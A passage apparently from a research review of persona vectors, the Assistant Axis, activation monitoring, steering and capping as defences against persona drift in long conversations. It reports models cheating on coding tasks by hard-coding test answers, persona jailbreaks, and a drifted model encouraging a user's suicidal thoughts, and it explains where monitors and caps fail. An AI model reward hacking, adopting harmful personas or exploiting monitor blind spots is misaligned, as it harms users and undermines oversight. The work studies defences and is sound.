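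In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) rebuilt the method on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model. To make an empathy vector, they had another model write 40 situations, such as a close friend losing their job, and five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair asked for compassion and the other for detachment. Llama responded to every situation under all ten prompts, which gave 400 replies.

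A judge model then scored the empathy in each reply from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded replies to compassionate prompts that scored below 50 and replies to detached prompts that scored above 50. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows the recipe of Runjin Chen and colleagues, also requires each reply to be coherent. Karny and colleagues averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply, then over the replies in each group. The persona vector is the compassionate average minus the detached one.

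Both groups responded to the same situations, so the subject matter should mostly cancel in the subtraction, but any other consistent difference between the groups stays in the vector. If the compassionate replies were usually longer, for example, the vector might partly measure length.

To score new text, the software projects its activations onto the vector:

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

Here a is the vector of new activations and b is the persona vector. The dot product a · b multiplies the matching entries of a and b and adds up the results, and ‖b‖ is the length of b.

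Suppose activations had only three numbers instead of thousands, and the averages were (4, 3, 1) for compassionate replies and (1, −1, 1) for detached ones. The vector is then their difference, (3, 4, 0), and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5.

| Activations | Dot product with (3, 4, 0) | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Detached average (1, −1, 1) | −1 | −0.2 |
| Compassionate average (4, 3, 1) | 24 | 4.8 |
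| An early reply (1, 0, 6) | 3 | 0.6 |
| A later reply (4, 2.5, −3) | 22 | 4.4 |

The early reply scores close to the detached average and the later one close to the compassionate average. The third number changed the most between the two replies, but it doesn't affect the scores because it didn't differ between the original groups. A projection of 4.4 means little by itself, so a monitor needs reference values such as the two averages.

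Karny and colleagues tested their vectors on 25 new system prompts per trait, which requested the trait at levels from 1 to 5. They projected the activations at each prompt's last token and measured how closely the result followed the requested level. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 0.34 for making things up. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the model's best layer. The test measures how well the projection reflects what the prompt requested, which may differ from how the model then behaves.

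Shorter prompts gave larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning. In a long context, a monitor's score could therefore change with length even if the model's character didn't.

Runjin Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering for training data that might teach an unwanted trait. The developer adds the persona vector for that trait to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector supplies the trait, training doesn't have to change the weights as much to fit the data. On the Bayesian account, this protects the prior odds from bad training data. It is less clear whether preventative steering would also slow drift in a long context, and Lu and colleagues list it among the ideas that still need exploring.

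### Building the Assistant Axis

A persona vector tracks one trait, but drift could involve many. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for a direction that measures how much a model resembles its default character overall. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to help list 275 roles, from gamers and editors to oracles and hive minds, and to write five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that characters would answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work.

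Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered every question under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model had played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers dropped the answers that weren't in role and averaged the activations over the rest. For comparison, each model also gave 1,200 answers as itself, with either no system prompt or a plain one such as "Respond as yourself".

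The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the model's own answers minus the average activation across all fully played roles. A high projection onto the axis means the model is close to its default character, and a low one means it is closer to the typical role.

Subtracting any two groups of answers would give some direction, so Lu and colleagues checked whether this one was a natural feature of the models. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction of variation among the roles ran from fantastical or dramatic characters to reviewers, consultants and analysts. Roles fell in very similar positions across the models (correlations above 0.92), and the default Assistant was almost at the professional end. This direction was similar to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above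 0.71 in the middle layer (1 would mean the same direction).

Nearly the same directions appeared when the pretrained version of Gemma processed answers written by the post-trained version. This fits the view that post-training selects and refines a character from those the model learned in pretraining. However, the directions that distinguish roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. Much of the rest probably concerns the content and wording of the reply.

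### What the axis shows during a conversation

In all three models that Lu and colleagues tested, coding or writing help kept the model near the Assistant, while therapy-like or philosophical talk moved it away. The pattern held with each of three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) playing the user, so one simulated user's habits are unlikely to have produced it. However, none of the conversations involved real users, and none of the tested models was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning.

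The published curves average many conversations at each turn, so they can't show whether any single conversation drifted gradually. If many conversations each shifted suddenly but at different turns, their average could still decline smoothly.

Lu and colleagues also grouped the users' messages by meaning and looked at which groups came before the highest and lowest projections. Technical questions, editing, practical advice and clearly limited tasks kept the models near the Assistant. The messages that moved them away fell into four groups:

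- pressing the model to reflect on its own workings
- demanding a description of what its experience is like
- asking for writing in a particular voice
- disclosing emotional distress

The third group includes ordinary creative work, so a low projection isn't necessarily a fault. Lu and colleagues tested how often it leads to harm in a separate two-turn experiment. They combined the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and followed each with 440 harmful requests, one at a time. The further the opening reply was from the Assistant, the more often the next reply was harmful. The correlation was moderate, ranging from 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value depending on the model.

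Squaring these correlations suggests that the projection accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in how often an opening led to harm. The specific role also matters a great deal, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gives more harmful answers. Harmful answers very rarely followed openings near the Assistant end, which is the most useful result for a monitor.

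The test doesn't show that drift over a long conversation predicts harm equally well. The instruction to play a demon was still in the context when the harmful request arrived, so it could have caused both the low projection and the harmful answer. One staged conversation illustrates how drift might lead to harm more slowly. The projection declined turn by turn as a distressed user grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B, and the model eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. A monitor could have raised an alarm before that reply, but it would have needed a threshold that didn't also flag many harmless conversations.

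### The latest message or the whole conversation

Lu and colleagues ran a regression on embeddings of 15,000 user messages. The latest user message predicted where the model's reply fell on the axis much better than it predicted how far the reply had moved from the previous one.

At first glance, this is evidence against slow accumulation. It suggests that the model responds to each message afresh, and that a distressed message gets a less Assistant-like reply whether it comes at turn 2 or turn 12.

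But this holds only if a message contains no clues about what came before it, and real messages contain many. For example, the tenth message of a conversation about loneliness shows the subject, and probably that the conversation has been going on for some time. Two hypothetical models show how much this matters.

In the first case, nothing accumulates. The latest message determines 65% of the variation in position, and the rest is random. Successive messages are similar, so their effects have a correlation of 0.55.

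In the second, every shift accumulates. Half of the conversations are on a subject that moves the model one unit away from the Assistant each turn, and the other half are on a neutral subject. Each turn also adds a random step with a standard deviation of 1.5. Conversations last 15 turns, and a message reveals only the subject and the turn number.

| | R² for position | R² for change |
|---|---|---|
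| Measured by Lu and colleagues | 0.53–0.77 | 0.10 |
| Nothing accumulates | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Everything accumulates | 0.58 | 0.10 |

Both invented models fit the measurements, so the regression can't distinguish between them. In the second, the change is hard to predict because each step is mostly random, but the position is easier to predict because ten small steps in the same direction add up. The result does rule out a version of the account in which each message moves the model by a large amount that is predictable from the message's wording.

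A better test keeps the last message the same and changes the history before it. *AMEL* (2026) did this with models that judge a series of items. Each item came after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgements, and in the skewed conditions 90% of those had the same verdict. The earlier verdicts biased the next one, but the bias stayed about the same from 5 judgements to 50. That could happen if the evidence had already saturated by the fifth judgement or if the model gave little weight to older turns. The study measured yes-or-no verdicts, not persona, so the same test on the Assistant Axis could give a different result.

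*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) provides contrary evidence. The model played the user in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, and the researchers projected its activations onto a direction for the user role. The projection declined as the conversations went on, with all four of the prompts used to describe the user. However, the published curves are quadratic fits, which would look smooth even if individual conversations changed suddenly. Projections are also hard to interpret. A detailed description of how the user writes lowered the average projection from −1.69 to −1.80, perhaps because the instructions suppressed the model's general idea of a user.

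The most direct experiment would be to send the same message after 2, 5, 10 and 15 turns of the same therapy-like conversation, but nobody seems to have done this. If the projection were the same each time, accumulation would have little to do with this kind of drift. The experiment would take little extra work, since Lu and colleagues' method already provides everything except the fixed message.

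### Following beliefs through a text

In the Bayesian account, a model revises its estimates as it reads. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, tracked this process in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using stories rather than conversations. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was from 0 to 10. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1.

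They then trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the activations at the end of each sentence, before the model had seen any question. On new stories, the typical error was about 0.09 for both emotions and genres, and 0.11 for a set of unrelated concepts. The activations therefore already contained the information behind the ratings while the model was reading.

The probes' raw predictions were poorly calibrated, meaning they were consistently too high or too low in parts of the range. The researchers largely corrected this with isotonic regression, which adjusts the predictions without changing their order. A drift monitor would probably need a similar correction before anyone could treat its score as a probability.

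The ratings rose and fell with the plot. In one story, happiness dropped when a boy fell into a hole, sadness rose when he found frightened creatures trapped there, and both reversed when he rescued them. This is what we would expect if the evidence in each sentence could point either way, and it shows that change over a context need not be a steady climb, as it is in many-shot prompts. But the study didn't calculate what an ideal Bayesian reader would have believed, so it shows only that the estimates change sensibly, not that they follow Bayes' theorem. The estimates are also about the story, and a model can recognise that a story is sad without becoming sad itself.

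The activations also encoded each sentence's position in the story. Karny and colleagues found that length affected their scores too, so a drift monitor should compare each conversation with harmless text of the same length, as Ding and colleagues did with their filler.

### When a fixed direction misleads

Monitoring with a fixed direction depends on that direction keeping its meaning throughout a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found cases where it doesn't. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to simple yes-or-no questions. They then replayed written conversations to the model, added a question with each possible answer, and checked which answer the probe scored as more factual.

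The probe continued to work on general science questions, but its scores on questions about the subject of the conversation could reverse within a few turns. After a conversation about the model's consciousness, for example, the probe scored the claim that the model has subjective experiences as more factual than its denial. The model's own answers changed too. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero in a conversation where it spoke as a spiritual authority on them.

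The reversals happened whether Gemma had written the conversation or was reading another model's words. They were much weaker after a science-fiction story clearly labelled as fiction. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores switched depending on which side was speaking.

A single running total can't easily explain this switching, because the total would have to move one way on one turn and back on the next. A fuller Bayesian account can explain it if the model learns from the context what both characters are like and then works out which one speaks next. Evidence about each character could build up over many turns, while the activations showed only the character speaking at that moment. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role play.

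A monitoring score calibrated on short chats could therefore be wrong, or even reversed, late in a long one. Lampinen and colleagues tested directions for factuality and ethics, so we don't know whether persona vectors have the same problem. In Lu and colleagues' case studies, low projections on the Assistant Axis did coincide with bad replies late in the conversation, which is mildly reassuring. A developer could test for this problem by rebuilding a persona vector from replies late in long conversations and comparing it with the original.

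Monitoring a direction can also miss a change. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) found that telling models to play a cynical character lowered their rated empathy by up to 0.74 points, but no persona prompt moved the projection on an empathy direction by more than 0.055. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but steering activations along that direction moved the rating and the projection together in Llama and Mistral. The prompts must therefore have lowered empathy mostly through other internal changes. If conversations can do the same, a steady projection doesn't prove that a model's character is unchanged.

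### What an alarm can trigger

Measuring a projection doesn't change the model's weights, context or activations, so monitoring helps only if it triggers some further action. If the software only records an alarm, the model samples its next reply from the same distribution as before.

A developer first has to decide when the alarm should sound, which is difficult in long conversations because the software checks them many times. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check becomes a 40% chance of at least one over ten independent checks. The developer should therefore set the threshold for whole conversations rather than for single replies. Requiring several low readings in a row would also reduce false alarms from a single poem or a brief role play, but the warning would come later.

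The alarm can then start any of the defences described so far, or bring in a person:

- The software can discard the latest reply and generate another.
- It can add a reminder, or an instruction about what has changed.
- It can trim the history or restart from a handover note.
- It can alter the activations for the next reply.
- It can pass the conversation to a human reviewer or, if a user is in distress, show them where to find help.

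Knowing what has changed may be more useful than knowing when. In tests by Leins and colleagues, a monitor helped far more when its findings shaped the reminder's wording than when they only set its timing. Their monitor was a panel of models reading the text, but persona vectors could supply similar information. For example, if the projection on a sycophancy vector were high, the software could ask the model for more honest disagreement. The Assistant Axis is less specific, because a low projection shows only that the model has moved away from its default character.

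The right response also depends on whether the model is reacting mainly to the latest message or to evidence built up over many turns, which the regression did not settle. If it is reacting mainly to the latest message, the software should address that message, for instance by adding an instruction right after it. Trimming the older history would achieve little and could lose the user's rules. If the evidence has built up over many turns, trimming would work better, because an instruction about one message would have to outweigh all of it. Software could check which applies during an alarm by copying the conversation, removing the older turns from the copy and measuring the projection again. If the projection returned to normal, the history was responsible and trimming would be worth the risk of losing the user's rules.

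## Steering and capping activations

Software that can read a model's activations can usually change them too. Steering shifts them by the same amount in every context, while capping corrects them only when they pass a limit. If drift comes from accumulated evidence, this difference should matter more as the context grows.

### How steering combines with examples

Bigelow and colleagues measured how steering and shots together affect a model. They chose five sets of 1,000 questions about behaviour that models rarely show at first but pick up within 128 shots. The sets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether a statement is something the model would say. "Yes" fits the persona for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model can't match the persona just by agreeing. The researchers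 could read the probability of the matching answer directly from the model's predictions.

They built each steering vector much like a persona vector, by contrasting questions that ended with the persona's answer with questions that ended with the opposite answer. They then added m times this vector to the activations while the model ran. A positive m pushes the model towards the persona and a negative m pushes it away. Steering worked at only one or a few layers, so they used the most effective layer in each model: 12 in Llama 3.1 8B, 14 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 20 in Gemma 2 9B.

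For each model and persona, they fitted one equation to 725 averages, covering 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of shots from 0 to 128:

log posterior odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds, N is the number of shots, γ sets how much evidence the shots carry and α discounts later ones. The new term, a × m, is the effect of steering. It follows from the linear representation hypothesis, which here assumes that a weighted sum of the activations gives the log odds of the persona. Adding a fixed vector changes any weighted sum by a fixed amount, so steering shifts the log odds equally in every context.

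A single value of γ fitted all the steering strengths, whereas γ would have to differ between them if steering changed how much each shot counted. The model needed more shots before it changed when steered against the persona, and fewer when steered towards it. Together, these results are good evidence that steering adds a constant. The constant needn't be a change of prior, because a fixed piece of evidence added to every context would give the same equation.

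On data left out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The equation did equally well on Llama 3.1 70B (0.98), which took on the personas after only a few shots. It also worked for a task with no persona, in which the shots swapped the sentiment labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on financial news (0.96). For traits that models already tend to claim, such as an interest in science, the correlation was lower (0.87).

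These correlations are a little less impressive than they look. Each test left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths but kept every number of shots, so it shows that the equation can predict the effect of a new steering strength, not that it can predict behaviour in a longer context. Many of the measured probabilities were also close to 1, and any curve that puts the jump in roughly the right place will correlate well with such data. Predicting where the jump occurs is a harder test, and the correlations there were still very good, at 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

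The equation holds only for moderate steering. Llama's probabilities followed it up to a strength of about 3 for the first three personas and 1.5 for the other two. Beyond that, steering no longer had the predicted effect, and at very large strengths the answers approached an even split between yes and no, even after many shots. Steering had no clear effect on another small model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues also found that the equation fits averages over 100 random sequences of shots better than it fits the raw data.

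### Why a fixed push only delays the shift

Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of shots at which the persona becomes as likely as not:

N* = [−(a × m + b) / γ]^(1 / (1−α))

Suppose the persona's log prior odds are −9.21, as in the earlier invented example, and the evidence from N shots is √N (γ = 1 and α = 0.5). The persona reaches even odds when √N = 9.21. Since 9.21² is 84.8, this happens at the 85th shot. If steering lowers the persona's log odds by 4, √N must reach 13.21 instead. Since 13.21² is 174.5, the crossing moves to the 175th shot.

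The shift is also sudden, which can make steering look more effective than it is. With 100 shots, steering lowers the probability of the persona from 69% to 4%, but with 200 shots the probability is 72% even with steering.

Stronger steering delays the crossing, to 297 shots at 8 units and 450 shots at 12. However, the evidence keeps growing with the context, while the breakdown at high strengths limits how much steering can be applied. Any usable amount of steering therefore fails at some context length, if the equation still holds there.

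An experiment by Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* gives a rough idea of how strong a real push is. They told Qwen 3 32B to play an amoral chatbot, then gave it one of 315 harmful requests, in nine languages. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the share of responses that gave clearly harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. If we treat these rates as probabilities of the unwanted persona, the push was worth about 1.3 units, which would move the crossing in the invented example only from 85 shots to 110. The conversion probably understates the push, because averaging over many requests makes a shift in the odds look smaller.

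### How a cap works

Lu and colleagues, who built the Assistant Axis, designed activation capping to keep a model near the Assistant end of it. Their rule is

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the vector of activations for one token at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on v, and τ is the threshold. If the projection is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Otherwise the minimum is zero and h doesn't change. The rule is called a cap, but it sets a lower limit on the projection, because high projections mean that the model is close to the Assistant.

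For example, suppose that v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), τ = 4 and the activations for a token are h = (1, 2, 5).

1. The projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, which is 1.8 below the threshold.
2. The rule adds 1.8 × v = (1.08, 1.44, 0) to the activations.
3. The new activations are (2.08, 3.44, 5), and their projection is exactly 4.

The third number stays at 5 because the axis doesn't involve it. A token with activations (4, 3, 1) has a projection of 4.8, so the rule doesn't change them.

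Lu and colleagues chose τ from the projections of the answers they had collected to build the axis. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and found that the 25th gave the best trade-off between reducing harm and preserving capabilities. They add that the average Assistant answer lies at about the same point. The percentile presumably counts down from the Assistant end, because most of the answers were role-played and should have lower projections, which would put the average Assistant answer near the top. A developer who counted up from the other end would set a much looser cap.

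A cap with its threshold at the Assistant's typical value also affects a well-behaved model. Ordinary answers vary around their average, so a good share of them, perhaps half, must fall slightly below the threshold and be corrected, though the corrections should be small.

Lu and colleagues found that they had to cap activations in several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. This is probably because each layer adds to the activations, so later layers can restore what an earlier correction removed. The researchers tried blocks of layers of different widths and at different depths. The best were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, both in the later half of the model.

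### What the tests of capping covered

The main test used 1,100 prompts, each combining a harmful persona with one question. One prompt tells the model to play an extremist who promotes violence to protect the environment, then asks how to disrupt businesses that pollute. Without a defence, these prompts drew harmful replies between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The same questions without the persona drew harmful replies at most 4.5% of the time.

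Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%. This is a relative reduction, so if it applied to the rates above, about a quarter to a third of the prompts would still draw harmful replies. A capped model under this attack is still far more harmful than a model that nobody has told to play a villain.

To see whether capping made the models less capable, Lu and colleagues ran four benchmarks, with the cap active at every token:

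| Benchmark | What it measures | Problems used |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | Knowledge across many fields | 1,400 |
| GSM8k | School mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

The researchers included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken soft skills. With the best settings, capping didn't reduce performance, and some settings slightly improved some scores.

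They chose the best settings using these same scores, so the results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, shows that this can be a real problem for plain steering. Raj picked settings on one set of data, allowing a limited loss of capability, and then checked them on new data. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still changed behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did. The changes in behaviour carried over well to the new data, so the loss of capability seems harder to predict.

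The evidence for longer conversations consists of a few case studies. Lu and colleagues replayed the exact user messages from conversations that had gone wrong, this time with the cap on. In the conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen now hedged and steered the user towards healthier behaviour. When playing an insider-trading broker, it stayed in character but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. Llama recognised the suicidal user's messages as a sign of serious distress.

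In the remaining case, a user told Qwen about a traumatic experience they were afraid to share with anyone else. Over the conversation, the uncapped model presented itself as the user's only companion, promised to be with them forever, and missed a possible reference to suicide. The capped model still offered support, but gently suggested contact with other people.

These replays are encouraging, but we can't tell from them how often capping works. The user's messages were written in response to the drifted model, so they kept up the pressure even after the capped model gave better replies. This makes the test demanding, although a real user might have calmed down or pushed harder. We would also need several replays both with and without the cap, because a conversation picked for its bad replies might go better on a second run even without it.

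The 60% figure therefore comes from short persona prompts, while the evidence on long conversations comes from a few replays. Neither test used many-shot prompts. A persona prompt describes the unwanted character directly, whereas a many-shot prompt gives evidence for it one example at a time, so a method that works against persona prompts may not work against many-shot prompts.

### What a cap could do against growing evidence

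Nobody seems to have compared a cap with a fixed push as the number of shots increases, so I inferred the comparison here from how the two methods work.

A cap makes whatever correction the current state requires. Suppose the projection on the axis tracked the log odds perfectly, and the cap prevented them from rising above −3, which is a probability of 4.7%. More shots would then make the correction larger without changing the behaviour. The invented example gives these probabilities for the unwanted persona:

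| Shots | No defence | Steering worth 4 units | Perfect cap | Cap that misses a fifth of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.5% | 0.03% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 11% | 0.2% | 4.7% | 11% |
| 100 | 69% | 4% | 4.7% | 27% |
| 200 | 99% | 72% | 4.7% | 46% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 4.7% | 73% |

Steering does better up to about 100 shots because it acts from the start, whereas the cap has no effect until the odds reach its limit. Beyond about 100 shots, the perfect cap does far better.

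The last column assumes that the axis carries only four fifths of the evidence. The cap again allows 6.21 units along the axis, enough to raise the log odds from −9.21 to −3, but the other fifth of the evidence affects behaviour through uncapped directions. Its effect grows with the context and brings the persona to even odds at 225 shots, so an incomplete cap, like a push, only delays the shift.

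The real axis probably doesn't capture everything that makes the model comply with persona prompts. The cap keeps projections in the capped layers from falling below the Assistant's typical value, yet the model still complied with many of the prompts, so its compliance must have come through other directions or other layers. The axis alone also can't separate a harmless character from a harmful one, as the angel and the demon showed. A developer could cap several directions, such as the axis and a vector for sycophancy, but each added limit might interfere with ordinary behaviour.

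The axis may also change its meaning as the context grows. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction for factuality could reverse within a few turns. Bigelow and colleagues found a less drastic change when they built steering vectors from prompts that already contained examples. After a single example, these vectors pointed in a noticeably different direction from the original one, and they had less effect when rescaled to the same length. If the Assistant Axis changes like this, a cap built from short answers could keep the projection onto the original axis steady late in a conversation while the character drifts.

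Like steering, even a perfect cap leaves the text that caused the drift in the context, so the unwanted persona could return once the software switches the cap off. Trimming that text first would make switching off the cap safer.

A researcher could test this directly and fairly easily by giving Qwen or Llama between 0 and 512 examples of misconduct in context, with no defence, with steering and with a cap, then judging the replies. If the equation holds, steering should move the curve to the right without flattening it. A complete cap should hold the rate of misconduct at a plateau, while an incomplete one should let it keep rising slowly.

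### Capping during long coding tasks

The best evidence that a cap can work in a long context comes from work on a different direction and a different problem. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. They used Qwen3.5-27B, a model that reasons before it acts, on programming tasks that could run to 120 turns and around 80,000 tokens.

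Some of the tasks had deliberately wrong tests, so the model could pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. A judge model had labelled passages from earlier runs where Qwen planned to cheat and others where it declined to. The researchers contrasted the two sets to get a cheating direction. They then capped the activations' projection onto this direction at a maximum value, at a single layer and only on the reasoning tokens.

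Without a defence, Qwen cheated on 27% of the impossible tasks and solved 75% of the same tasks when the tests were correct. With capping, cheating fell to 3% or lower, and the share of tasks solved didn't change significantly. The model's context was long and full of its own work and tool results, so this is evidence that capping can work in realistic conditions.

This result is weaker evidence about drift, because the incorrect tests gave the model a reason to cheat however much text had accumulated. The activations also looked more like a series of decisions than a slow change of character. Meek and colleagues noticed that the projection was especially unstable shortly before the model cheated or wrote about cheating. A cap is well suited to brief spikes because it can remove them without changing the activations on the tokens in between.

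Two simpler methods did at least as well. Adding a written list of principles against reward hacking to the prompt reduced cheating to 2%. Plain steering with an optimised vector reduced it to zero, and the share of tasks solved rose to 82%. Meek and colleagues expect written principles to become less effective in long contexts because of compaction and conflicting instructions. This is plausible because summaries often drop rules. But in these tasks, a developer would have had little reason to prefer capping to a good prompt.

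They also tried floors, the form of capping used with the Assistant Axis. Their floor pushed the model towards reasoning that referred to the written principles, and it tended to work less well than the upper limit on cheating. The floor and the upper limit acted on different directions, so this doesn't show that floors are worse in general. It may be easier to remove a signal that precedes misconduct than to add one that reliably produces good conduct.

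Apart from this study, there is little evidence on larger and newer models. Lu and colleagues didn't test capping on frontier models, models in reasoning mode or mixture-of-experts models, a common design in which only part of the network handles each token. Nobody seems to have published a replication of capping along the Assistant Axis on any of these types of model.

### Thresholds in other languages

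A threshold set on one kind of text may be wrong for another. Yoo and colleagues rebuilt the Assistant Axis for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages and compared the model's average projection in its ordinary state with the English threshold. They found that the average was above the threshold in English but below it in the other 30 languages, and generally furthest below in languages that are rare on the web.

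They didn't run the cap itself, but under its rule, a cap calibrated in English would alter the typical harmless reply in every other language, with the largest changes in rarer languages. This could make the model safer in those languages, where persona jailbreaks succeed more often, or it could make the replies worse.

Setting a separate threshold for each language would fix only part of the problem, because the axis itself also differs between languages. Its cosine similarity to the English axis averaged 0.74, ranging from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. The axis is also harder to measure in rarer languages, because the model fully played its assigned role in only 38% of answers, compared with 82% in common languages. The difference between axes may matter less in practice than it appears, since steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage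 points more harmful help than steering along the English one.

A change in length or subject could cause the same trouble as a change in language. Meek and colleagues had to choose new thresholds when they moved from programming to questions in ordinary prose, where they used 91 examples for tuning. A cap calibrated on single answers may likewise need a different threshold for long conversations.

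### The cost to role-play

Capping activations along the Assistant Axis is most likely to harm a model's ability to play a character, which none of the four benchmarks measures. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues told Qwen it was a debugger and asked its name. Without steering, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. The direction that helps a model resist harmful personas therefore seems to control how fully it adopts any persona.

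Fiction and simulations often need the model to leave the Assistant persona. A cap would probably worsen the drift in simulations such as Leins and colleagues' students with ADHD. It might still allow light role-play, since the capped Qwen would act as an information broker but refused to help with crimes. Finding out how much a cap reduces the quality of fiction would require comparing capped and uncapped outputs.

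A developer could switch the cap off when a user asks for fiction, but this would also remove it for persona jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. The software would need a separate check for whether the role is harmless, and attackers would then try to fool that check. A looser threshold would allow more role-play but also more harmful replies.

A narrower direction might do less damage, but it can still affect fiction. Meek and colleagues asked their model for short stories in which the protagonist has something to lose by answering a question honestly. Steering towards the cheating direction made the protagonists lie more often, and steering away made them somewhat more honest. The experiment used plain steering and only six story prompts, but it suggests that a defence against cheating at programming can change how fictional characters behave.

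### Who can use these methods

Steering and capping add no text to the context and very little computation compared with running the model. More effort goes into building the direction, tuning the threshold and layers, and checking the results again for each new model. As with monitoring, only the provider can do this for a commercial model. Anthropic and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia built a public demo for viewing activations along the Assistant Axis, but Lu and colleagues say that turning capping into a production system is still an open challenge.

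Anyone who runs an open model can add a cap, remove it, or steer in the opposite direction. Steering away from the Assistant made the persona prompts slightly more successful. A cap can therefore protect the users of a service from drift and from each other's jailbreaks, but it can't protect an open model from the person running it.
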